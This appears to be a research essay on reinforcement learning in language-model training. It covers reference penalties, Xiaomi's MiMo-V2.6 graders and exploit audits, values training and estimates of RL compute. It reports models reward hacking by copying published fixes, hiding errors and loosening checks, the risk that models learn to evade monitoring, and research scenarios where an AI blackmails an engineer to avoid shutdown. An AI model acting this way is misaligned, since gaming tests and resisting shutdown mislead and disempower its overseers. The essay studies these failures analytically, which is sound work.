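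The essay also describes a middle case in which every response looks human but the overall pattern does not. Suppose a developer uses RL to train an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even though no single character had that goal and RL had selected only among human-like behaviors.

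*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that enough RL makes the persona theory fail entirely, because RL favors whatever strategy earns reward, even if no human-like character would adopt it. It doesn't specify how much RL this would take. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior and considers it a risky basis for Anthropic's safety plans.

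Marks and colleagues concede part of this. They expect that massively scaling up post-training would make models less like their base models and could create goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed their theory predicting behavior any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. Their observation was published in February 2026, so it does not cover later training runs.

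### What the view predicts

If RL mainly selects among things the base model can already do, it should raise the success rate of single attempts much more than pass@k for large k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average will almost certainly solve it at least once in ten thousand, so RL can add little to pass@10,000. If an RL-trained model found solutions that its base model doesn't find even in a huge number of attempts, that would count against the view.

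RL should also do badly when it starts from a weak model. Mao and colleagues found this in OLMo-2. Copies saved early in pretraining barely improved even with correct rewards, while later copies did improve with them. Copies from a final stage of training, on curated data, sometimes improved greatly even with random rewards. But a copy's score before RL was a poor guide to how much RL could improve it. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards. So a developer who sees a behavior very rarely, or not at all, cannot conclude that RL would struggle to bring it out.

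The evidence on skills learned from scratch is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities their base models lacked.

The view also predicts, less firmly, that a model's written reasoning will stay readable as RL grows, since a human-like character should think in human-like language. Marks and colleagues expect this only if the model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts. If the model treats it as scratch work for producing the Assistant's answer, their theory gives no reason for the text to stay readable. They do not know which is the case.

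## The view that other controls are replacing the reference penalty

Even if RL can move a model far from its starting point, developers may be able to control where it goes. On this view, they don't need the reference penalty because they have more precise ways to discourage bad behavior. They repair faulty tests, search training tasks for exploits, grade how a model reached its answer and teach it values before RL begins. They can also decline to release a model that turns out badly, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

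The view is mostly implicit in developers' accounts of how they train their models. One of the fullest accounts is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), in which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes training the model family of that name. Xiaomi leaves out the reference penalty without comment and describes its other controls at length, but it does not argue that they replace the penalty.

### An objective without a reference penalty

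The family has two main models: Pro, with 1.02 trillion parameters, and Flash, with 310 billion. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi trained both with a version of GRPO, mostly on programming tasks, at a cost of $2.6 million for Pro. In simplified form, each token that the model generated adds

r × M × A × log p

to the quantity that training maximizes. Here A is the attempt's advantage, and p is the probability that the current model gives the token. The ratio r is the same one that PPO clips, but here training treats it as a fixed weight. M is 1 when r lies within the clipping bounds and 0 when it does not, so tokens outside the bounds have no effect on the update. No term compares the current model with the model from before RL.

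The bounds start at 0.2 and 5.0, far wider than the 0.8 and 1.2 of a typical PPO setup. In the earlier example, the exploit's probability took 35 updates at the 20% limit to pass one half. With the wider bounds, four fivefold increases would be enough if the exploit depended on a single token. A real update would usually change a probability by much less than fivefold, but bounds this wide do little to keep a model near its starting point.

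Xiaomi uses them mainly to control entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It sets one pair of bounds for attempts that scored above their group's average and another for attempts that scored below it. When entropy falls too low, Xiaomi widens the first pair and narrows the second, and it does the reverse when entropy rises too high. This helps keep the model from becoming too repetitive or too random.

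A model's behavior can change greatly while its entropy stays the same. If training swapped the probabilities of the ordinary solution (0.899) and the exploit (0.001) in the earlier example, entropy would not change, but the model would use the exploit about nine times out of ten. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 6.1, so a reference penalty would discourage the change.

Other controls in *MiMo-V2.6* also serve mainly to keep training stable and efficient. A length penalty subtracts reward from successful attempts that run much longer than other successful attempts at the same problem. It applies only to problems that the model solves often enough, so the model can still explore at length on hard ones. The threshold depends on the current model's own attempts, so it changes as the model changes.

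Xiaomi also penalizes malformed output and faulty calls to software tools. Training gives the faulty tokens no credit in an attempt with a positive advantage and counts them more heavily against the model in one with a negative advantage. (The formula for this contains a β, but that β scales the penalties on other tokens and has nothing to do with KL.)

The frozen router is the only one of these controls that keeps part of the model exactly as it started. MiMo-V2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a small network called the router sends each token to a few of several hundred subnetworks called experts. When Xiaomi let RL change Pro's router, the busiest expert's load in one layer rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 updates, while 22% of the experts became almost idle. When Xiaomi then put the original router back into the update-20 model, the load evened out and benchmark scores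 did not change.

Xiaomi froze the router to balance the workload. The rest of the network could still learn new behavior, good or bad. A reference penalty might not have prevented the imbalance, because it applies only to changes in the model's output probabilities.

### Closing off shortcuts

Xiaomi's early models tended to look up answers. In one task, a model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It installed a newer release and read the fixed code. In another task, a model read the change history of a bug report for Django, a web framework, to find the original repair. Code copied this way can pass every test, so RL would reinforce the copying.

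Before RL, Xiaomi turned some of these cases into training examples in which the model notices its faulty reasoning and returns to the assigned task. Xiaomi reports that these examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure. It then removed build logs, leftover patches, cached files and later code history from the training environments and blocked network access to published fixes.

Next, a separate AI agent searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi kept closing exploits and rerunning the agent until it could not find a successful one in any environment. Xiaomi also checked whether the tests were sound. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged whether each solution was correct. Xiaomi reviewed the task when this judgment differed from the test result.

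*MiMo-V2.6* acknowledges that a model may discover shortcuts during training that these checks missed, so Xiaomi also audited attempts throughout the run. On programming tasks, an AI grader reset the reward to zero when it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or external answer.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both models. This is encouraging, but the figure includes only hacks that Xiaomi detected, and Xiaomi does not estimate how many its checks missed. The true share could be as high as 4% if the checks caught half of all hacks, or 20% if they caught a tenth. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacks per update.

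Detection may also get harder as training continues, because of the incentive to evade monitoring that Baum analyzed. Xiaomi's published examples are easy to recognize partly because the model wrote down its intention to look for an existing fix, which models may not always do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

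### Grading solutions that pass the tests

A solution can pass the tests without copying an answer and still be bad. It might hide an error instead of fixing it, or add special cases just to satisfy the tests. A pass-or-fail reward gives such a solution the same score as a careful one.

Xiaomi's response is group grading, which Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe in detail. An AI grader sees all the attempts at a task together, along with the code and test results, and it can run further checks. It scores the passing solutions on five criteria:

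- whether the approach suits the problem
- how precisely the solution carries it out
- whether it makes only necessary changes
- whether it avoids side effects
- whether it fits the surrounding code

Training then shifts credit from the worse solutions to the better ones. Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass, so each has an advantage of 0.5. The grader ties seven for first place and finds that the eighth relies on a workaround for the specific tests. In Flash's settings, the seven get a factor of 1 and the workaround gets 0.2. Training multiplies each advantage by its factor, then scales all eight up to keep their total the same. The seven good solutions end up at about 0.56 each and the workaround at 0.11.

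Dong and colleagues compared RL with and without this grading on Flash, using only programming tasks. Without it, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, fell from 58.5% at update 20 to 50.2% at update 28, and they stopped the run. With it, the model scored 62.2% at update 28 and later peaked at 63.4%. They also tried marking down weak solutions without restoring the total credit, but entropy more than doubled in 30 updates and benchmark scores became erratic.

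*MiMo-V2.6* describes separate audits which found that models trained without group grading increasingly used workarounds to pass tests. They loosened input checks, hid errors and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Models trained with the grader tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the task. This supports both the worry and the proposed remedy, because RL did push the model toward unwanted ways of passing, and a better grader seems to have countered that push.

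Xiaomi gives no counts for these workarounds. In a blind comparison on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the model trained with grading an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the other model. But Claude used the same five criteria as the training grader, so the higher score shows that the model learned what those criteria reward and is weaker evidence about faults they leave out. Xiaomi also reports no run with a reference penalty, so these experiments don't show whether the penalty would have prevented the same drift.

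The grader also has less influence when good solutions are scarce. Suppose only one of 16 attempts passes, and it uses a workaround. There is no better solution to receive its credit. Under the settings that Dong and colleagues give for Flash, including a cap on the scaling, its advantage falls from 0.94 to about 0.32. Training still makes the workaround more likely, about a third as strongly as before. Only a solution that depends on a leaked or external answer loses its reward entirely. (For some easier programming tasks, Xiaomi instead multiplies the test result by separate scores for the solution and for the model's behavior, so a passing workaround can earn very little.)

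The grader for both models is a copy of Pro from before RL. So Xiaomi still uses a frozen earlier model in training, but to judge quality rather than to measure change. The grader did not improve during the run, while Pro's DeepSWE score rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. Judging a solution is easier than writing one when the test results are available, so a weaker model may still be a useful grader. It is less clear whether such a grader can detect the tricks of a much stronger model.

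### Teaching values before RL

Graders and cleaned environments work on the tasks that developers include in training. Another way to replace the reference penalty would be to give a model values that guide it in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), is the leading example.

Researchers studied fictional situations in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

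Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

A different dataset matched that result with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of alignment tests than the models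 trained on temptations like those in the evaluation.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, before teaching it to hold conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if their developers first train them on different documents about how models should behave.

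These results suggest that teaching a model reasons can influence its behavior in situations very different from the training examples. To see whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had received the constitution documents kept their advantage and improved further.

However, this RL used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it doesn't show whether values survive long training on tasks where cheating earns more reward, which matters most here. Kutasov and colleagues say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it. In August 2026, Anthropic described a separate project in which AI agents developed alignment training. Anthropic noted that it had not tested whether the gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

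Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious training data also generalized poorly. Kutasov and colleagues found better data for one family of problems after many attempts. Lindsey's remark is a reason to doubt that developers can count on finding such data for every problem, especially one they haven't noticed.

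### General and targeted restraint

A reference penalty discourages whatever the reference model would rarely do, including kinds of misbehavior that nobody has foreseen, whereas a grader discourages only the misbehavior it detects.

Suppose a model almost always gives an ordinary solution, which earns 0.5. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of each of three unusual responses: an exploit that developers know about, an exploit that they have not foreseen, and a new solution that is better than the ordinary one. All three pass the tests and earn 1.0. If developers add a grader, it gives the known exploit zero but cannot tell the unforeseen exploit from the new solution. The formula for the penalized objective then gives these results, with the rows without a penalty showing the limit as β approaches zero:

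| | Ordinary solution | Known exploit | Unforeseen exploit | New, better solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| No grader, no penalty | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Grader only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty only (β = 0.2) | 96.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Grader and penalty | 97.6% | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The grader eliminates the known exploit, but the unforeseen one then accounts for half of all attempts. The penalty keeps both exploits rare, but it keeps the better solution just as rare because it penalizes unusual responses whether or not they are good.

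The main argument for dropping the penalty is that a penalty strong enough to stop any rare exploit from taking over will also stop any equally rare discovery from doing so. At β = 0.2, moving all the probability onto a one-in-a-thousand response incurs a penalty of about 1.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no improvement in reward can offset that. This is a serious drawback for developers who share Silver and Sutton's hope that AI will find things people have not.

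The penalty also does little about bad behavior that is already common in the reference model. Human programmers often look up existing fixes, so a reference model may assign that behavior a fairly high probability. Claude Sonnet 4 already misbehaved in 22% of the tests that Kutasov and colleagues used. If it had been the reference model for further RL, the penalty would have penalized the new model for moving away from that behavior, even when the change was an improvement. Kutasov and colleagues think pretraining was partly the cause, because the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do. In a case like this, developers need a targeted correction, and the penalty makes that correction harder.

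Developers therefore lose more protection without the reference penalty when their graders miss more errors. In formal mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof, so an unusual argument that passes is almost certainly valid, and the penalty would mostly discourage useful new arguments. Programming tests miss more errors, and many everyday tasks have no exact check. Xiaomi uses AI graders for much of its professional and design work, where a response that only looks good to the grader can earn the same reward as one that is good.

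## How much computing power goes into reinforcement learning

The argument that the restraints are weakening depends on RL being a growing part of training, and the public evidence indicates that it is. Developers used very little computing power for RL when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but by mid-2025 at least one of them was showing charts in which RL matched pretraining. RL's current share at the leading companies is much harder to determine, partly because the answer can change tenfold or more with the unit of measurement.

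### What developers have disclosed

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise their budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI, collected this and other clues in May 2025.

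OpenAI supplied the best known of them. When it launched its o3 model in April 2025, it showed a chart in which o3 had ten times the training computation of o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly counts only RL, because the earliest point for o1 shows a score of about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a ten-thousandth of o3's computation. A model with so little training in total would be very unlikely to score that high. The chart gives only a ratio, not the amount of computation either model used.

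xAI went further in July 2025. Ord describes a chart from the launch video for its Grok 4 model that suggests RL had grown to the size of pretraining. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had a budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, announced that post-training for its Composer 1.5 model had used more computation than pretraining the base model.

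| Date | Model | Disclosure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times as much as o1 | Computation, probably RL only |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | About as much as pretraining | Computation, RL only |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Cost of training after the base model |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of pretraining | Cost of all post-training |
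| February 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining | Computation for all post-training |
| September 2026 | Cognition SWE-2 | Three times as many as before | RL environments |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | Cost of the final RL run |

None of these disclosures gives an absolute amount of RL computation for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ord notes that developers often keep this data confidential, and that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its charts for o1.

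The ratios are also easy to misread. If post-training uses 10% as much compute as pretraining, it makes up about 9% of the combined total, and if it uses the same amount, it makes up half. A ratio can be high simply because the base model took little compute to pretrain. When a developer starts from another developer's model, the ratio may leave out most of the RL. For example, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a programming model that the company built by running RL on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive RL for programming, which a ratio based only on Cognition's compute would omit.

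A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a developer used a lot of computation for RL. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain the original base model, and that the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less than 0.01%. Both models scored well because their developers had first fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models.

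Finally, most of the figures cover only the training that produced the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers are 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Xiaomi's $2.6 million figure also excludes its trial runs, including one that trained Pro for at least 20 steps with an unfrozen router.

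### One training run in operations and in dollars

Xiaomi has published enough about MiMo-V2.6-Pro to compare its RL with its pretraining in more than one unit. The number of RL steps matters here, and several sources agree on it. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the run took 30 steps and about 750,000 rollouts. Each step used 16 rollouts on each of 1,568 prompts, and 30 such steps come to 752,640. The timeline of failures and restarts in *MiMo-V2.6* also covers 30 steps. (A graph in the same document extends to step 52, but it shows a smaller, programming-only experiment on Flash.)

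The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Learning from a token takes six operations per active parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Pro has 42 billion active parameters, the ones that process any given token, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens.
- Each RL step used between 2.7 and 3.7 billion training tokens, the range that Xiaomi gives. Generating or reading each token during the rollout takes two operations per active parameter, on top of the six for learning from it.
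- Pretraining ran on Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and used 15–35% of that capacity. An hour on one chip cost between $1.50 and $3.00. Denain and Wu make these assumptions for Z.ai and MiniMax, and Xiaomi's true figures may differ.

Pretraining then took 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴. The RL run took 8 × 42 billion × 81–111 billion operations, or about 2.7–3.7 × 10²².

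| | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 81–111 billion | 0.3–0.4% |
| Operations | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.7–3.7 × 10²² | 0.4–0.5% |
| Cost | $9–42 million | $2.6 million | 6–29% |

At the midpoints of the capacity and price ranges, pretraining cost about $19 million and RL cost about 14% of that. Relative to pretraining, the RL run therefore looks about thirty times larger in dollars than in operations.

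The estimate for operations is probably somewhat low. It ignores attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Pro's rollouts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If each were one unbroken text, Xiaomi's listed layer sizes imply that attention would add about 60% to the RL figure and about 15% to the pretraining figure. The estimate also omits the grader that Xiaomi runs and the groups of rollouts it discards, in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Even if Xiaomi discarded half of all rollouts, RL would be about 1% of pretraining with all these additions included. Counting the additional training that Xiaomi did between pretraining and RL would lower the ratio.

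The dollar estimate depends heavily on the price of a chip. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news report written while the run was under way, put the combined cost of training Pro and Flash at about $30,900 an hour. According to 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), Xiaomi used about 4,000 chips. If those chips trained both models, each cost $7.70 an hour, far above the range Denain and Wu assume. Xiaomi may have used newer and faster chips, or more of them. If it paid the same hourly price for H800-class chips in pretraining, pretraining cost about $65 million and RL cost only 4% of that, which is still several times the ratio of RL to pretraining measured in operations.

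RL is expensive per operation because it leaves chips idle much of the time. In pretraining, a chip processes long stretches of text in parallel. In a rollout, the model writes one token after another and waits for programs to run, and sometimes other work has to wait for a slow attempt to finish. Xiaomi's $2.6 million would pay for about 1.2 million H800 hours at $2.25 an hour, and the run needed about 1% of the operations the chips could have performed in that time. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses 5–20% of chips' capacity in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so 1% is low but not implausible.

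DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar gap. Epoch AI repeated an estimate that the model's RL took 2 trillion tokens, cost about $1 million and used about 20% as much computation as pretraining. That estimate now looks much too high, because the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first stage of the project, would have had to average about 380,000 tokens each to reach 2 trillion. DeepSeek's chart shows the average rising from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Even if rollouts had averaged 9,000 tokens throughout, the run would have taken about 0.5% as many operations as pretraining, while the $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for the whole project was about 5% of the cost of pretraining.

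A claim such as "RL is now 10% of training" therefore means little without a unit. Operations and tokens are better measures than dollars of how far training can push a model, because a company pays for chips even while they wait for a test suite to finish and aren't changing the model. Spending is a better indicator of how seriously a company takes RL.

### A forecast that RL would run out of room

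Epoch AI's May 2025 essay projected that if RL computation kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow no faster than total training computation, which was rising about fourfold a year when the essay was published.

How soon RL catches up with the largest training runs depends on how much computation it used at the start. If it started at a hundredth of their computation and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about ten months, allowing for growth in the largest runs. If it started at a thousandth, it would take about fifteen months.

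xAI's chart for Grok 4 appeared only two months after the forecast. If it was accurate, xAI had already arrived. Cursor announced that it had passed the same point, at least relative to its own base model, within nine months. Ord judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably not far off. Early in 2026, a reply in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, apparently his own, put the remaining room at about tenfold, with another tenfold available after that because OpenAI had already trained a model, GPT-4.5, with ten times as much computation. By August, Patel was guessing that RL had become nearly half of training computation.

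So the forecast was roughly right about the fastest-moving companies, as far as outsiders can tell, but it fits developers of open models less well. In December 2025, DeepSeek's post-training as a whole cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining. In September 2026, sixteen months after the forecast, Xiaomi's RL used about 1% or less of the number of operations used in pretraining. Yet Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, said this was probably the largest single RL run among open models, according to 新智元.

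Epoch AI also predicted that RL growth would slow after RL caught up with pretraining, but these figures can't show whether that happened at the leading companies. If it did, a flat RL share would be poor evidence that optimization pressure had stopped rising. For example, if RL and pretraining start at equal size and both grow fourfold a year, the RL share stays at 50% while the amount of RL quadruples.

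### What more RL buys

Developers will keep increasing RL only if it keeps improving their models. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the score of a model in RL follows an S-shaped curve as computation increases. In simplified notation,

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (H / C)ˢ)

where C is the RL computation so far, H is the amount that takes the model halfway to its ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is. Take a start of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and s = 1. Going from a hundredth of H to a tenth adds 5 points. The next two tenfold increases add about 25 points each, and the one after that adds only 5 again.

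The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't show where the curve will level off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run has to be long enough to approach its ceiling before anyone can estimate the ceiling reliably.

Ord's estimate of the returns to RL comes from the middle of the curve. In OpenAI's launch graphs for o1, letting the model think for 100 times as long raises its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase in RL therefore adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking time, so matching the jump from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, since four tenfold increases in RL across o1 and o3 took the score from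 about 26% to 88%.

Scaling up RL was worthwhile while it used little compute compared with pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is not feasible. He expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which RL would no longer deliver gains for little extra compute.

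Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. It comes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord found a version of the o1 graph that labels the relative amounts of computation, which answers part of this complaint. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small expense, and that better methods can make performance rise faster with computation. It cites a study of RL scaling in which one method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation, though the study used far less computation than o1 or o3 did.

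Doubling the slope would reduce the four tenfold increases in Ord's estimate to two, so 10,000 times as much RL would become 100 times. An improvement in method could therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, which is a good reason not to rely on the 10,000 figure. Cognition's result also suggests that returns to RL had not run out by September 2026, at least in programming. Its extra RL on Kimi K3 added five or six points on many benchmarks. But Cognition also tripled its number of RL environments and changed its training method, so the gain doesn't measure the return to computation alone.

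Epoch AI agrees with much of the rest of Ord's case. Both think RL helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, which cost more every time someone uses the model. They disagree about how long this extra cost will last. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

### The best split between pretraining and RL

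Shen and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget. They used chess because such experiments would be prohibitively expensive with large language models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and finally ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

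The RL comparison used four model sizes, with copies saved at 8 to 11 points in pretraining. Stopping pretraining early left more of the compute budget for RL, but RL then started from a weaker model. When the budget was small, the best runs used nearly all of it for pretraining. The RL share of the best runs grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

Two regularities let them predict the outcome of other splits. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL. And the more games it had seen, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in RL. In their notation, with R the score on the puzzles,

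R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where L is the pretraining error, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL computation and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The function f converts pretraining error into a score at that reference amount, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL.

A simpler model shows why splitting the budget between pretraining and RL works best under such a law. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds *a* points and each tenfold increase in RL adds *b* points. If a share *x* of the budget goes to RL, the part of the score that depends on the split is *a* × log₁₀(1 − *x*) + *b* × log₁₀(*x*), which is highest at *x* = *b* / (*a* + *b*). If pretraining adds 30 points and RL adds 10, the best RL share is 25%, whatever the budget. In the chess models, the best share rises with the budget because more pretraining makes RL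 more productive, while pretraining brings diminishing gains.

Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to score hundreds of possible splits at each budget. The predicted best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, but they did not train a separate model for each split. Both regularities also held in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained mostly on mathematical text, though they did not work out the best RL share for that model.

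The chess results don't justify extending the rise from 20% to 28% up to the half that Patel guessed. The largest budget in the calculation was 10²¹ operations, and Xiaomi's pretraining alone took more than 7,000 times as much. The share rose by eight points as the models grew about fourteenfold, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rise for each further fourteenfold increase.

Chess is also a single skill. The model is pretrained only on games and then trained with RL on puzzles, and a computer can check every answer exactly. A developer of a general model has to divide pretraining among thousands of subjects and can write good automatic checks for only some of them. Even in chess, the best split between pretraining and RL depends on how success is measured. The shares above maximize the chance that a single attempt solves the puzzle. For the chance that at least one of 16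 attempts solves it, adding compute to pretraining often helped more than adding it to RL.

Finally, Shen and colleagues measure compute in operations, not dollars. If each RL operation costs ten times as much as a pretraining operation, a model with 28% of its operations in RL has about 80% of its cost there. A developer trying to get the most from a fixed dollar budget would then put less than 28% of its operations into RL. The experiment does show that raising the RL share can be the sensible response to a larger budget, even for a developer with no particular preference for RL.

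### A limit on pretraining would favor RL

Regulation could also change the balance. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with ten equally likely options.

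Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more RL.

Kaplan's last point follows from what the two stages optimize. Pretraining directly lowers perplexity, so a limit on perplexity is mostly a limit on pretraining. RL rewards results and can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text. In the chess experiments, RL substantially raised puzzle scores from the same pretrained model. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its products by spending more on RL. A rule meant to slow AI down would then increase the part of training that most worries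 Christiano and Greenblatt. No such limit exists, so we don't know how strong this effect would be. Regulators could also combine perplexity with tests of what models can do.

### More spending is not always more pressure

Suppose a developer triples its RL budget. Whether this triples the pressure on any particular behavior depends on what the money buys.

Extra computing power may go into new tasks, like the extra environments at Cognition. Xiaomi divided its run among programming, general office work, visual design, cybersecurity and following instructions in long texts. If the number of tasks and the budget both triple, each task gets as many rollouts as before. A trick that works in only one environment then gets no extra reinforcement, while a habit that earns reward in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets three times as much. Greenblatt is worried about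 these general habits, and wider training makes that problem worse.

The money may also pay for longer attempts. According to 爱范儿, Xiaomi had spent $806,349 when Pro had finished 12 steps, or about $67,000 a step. The remaining 18 steps cost about $101,000 each, roughly 50% more, for the same number of rollouts per step, so the number of rewards per dollar fell. Part of the increase in cost may reflect restarts, but *MiMo-V2.6* also reports that token use generally grew as scores improved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on seven times as many rollouts as Pro, even though Pro's run processed more tokens and cost far more. Longer attempts give a model more chances to find an unusual route to a high score, so they bring a different kind of optimization pressure.

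In Pro's run, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5%, and grading 12.7%, or about $330,000. Spending on a grader that catches exploits reduces the pressure toward them, so a company that doubled its grading budget and changed nothing else would report a higher RL share but might well end up with a better-behaved model.

Larger batches can have a similar effect. Pro's 750,000 rollouts produced only 30 steps. If Xiaomi had divided them into batches of 250, it would have made about 3,000 noisier updates, each with its own clipping limit, and might have used about the same amount of computing power.

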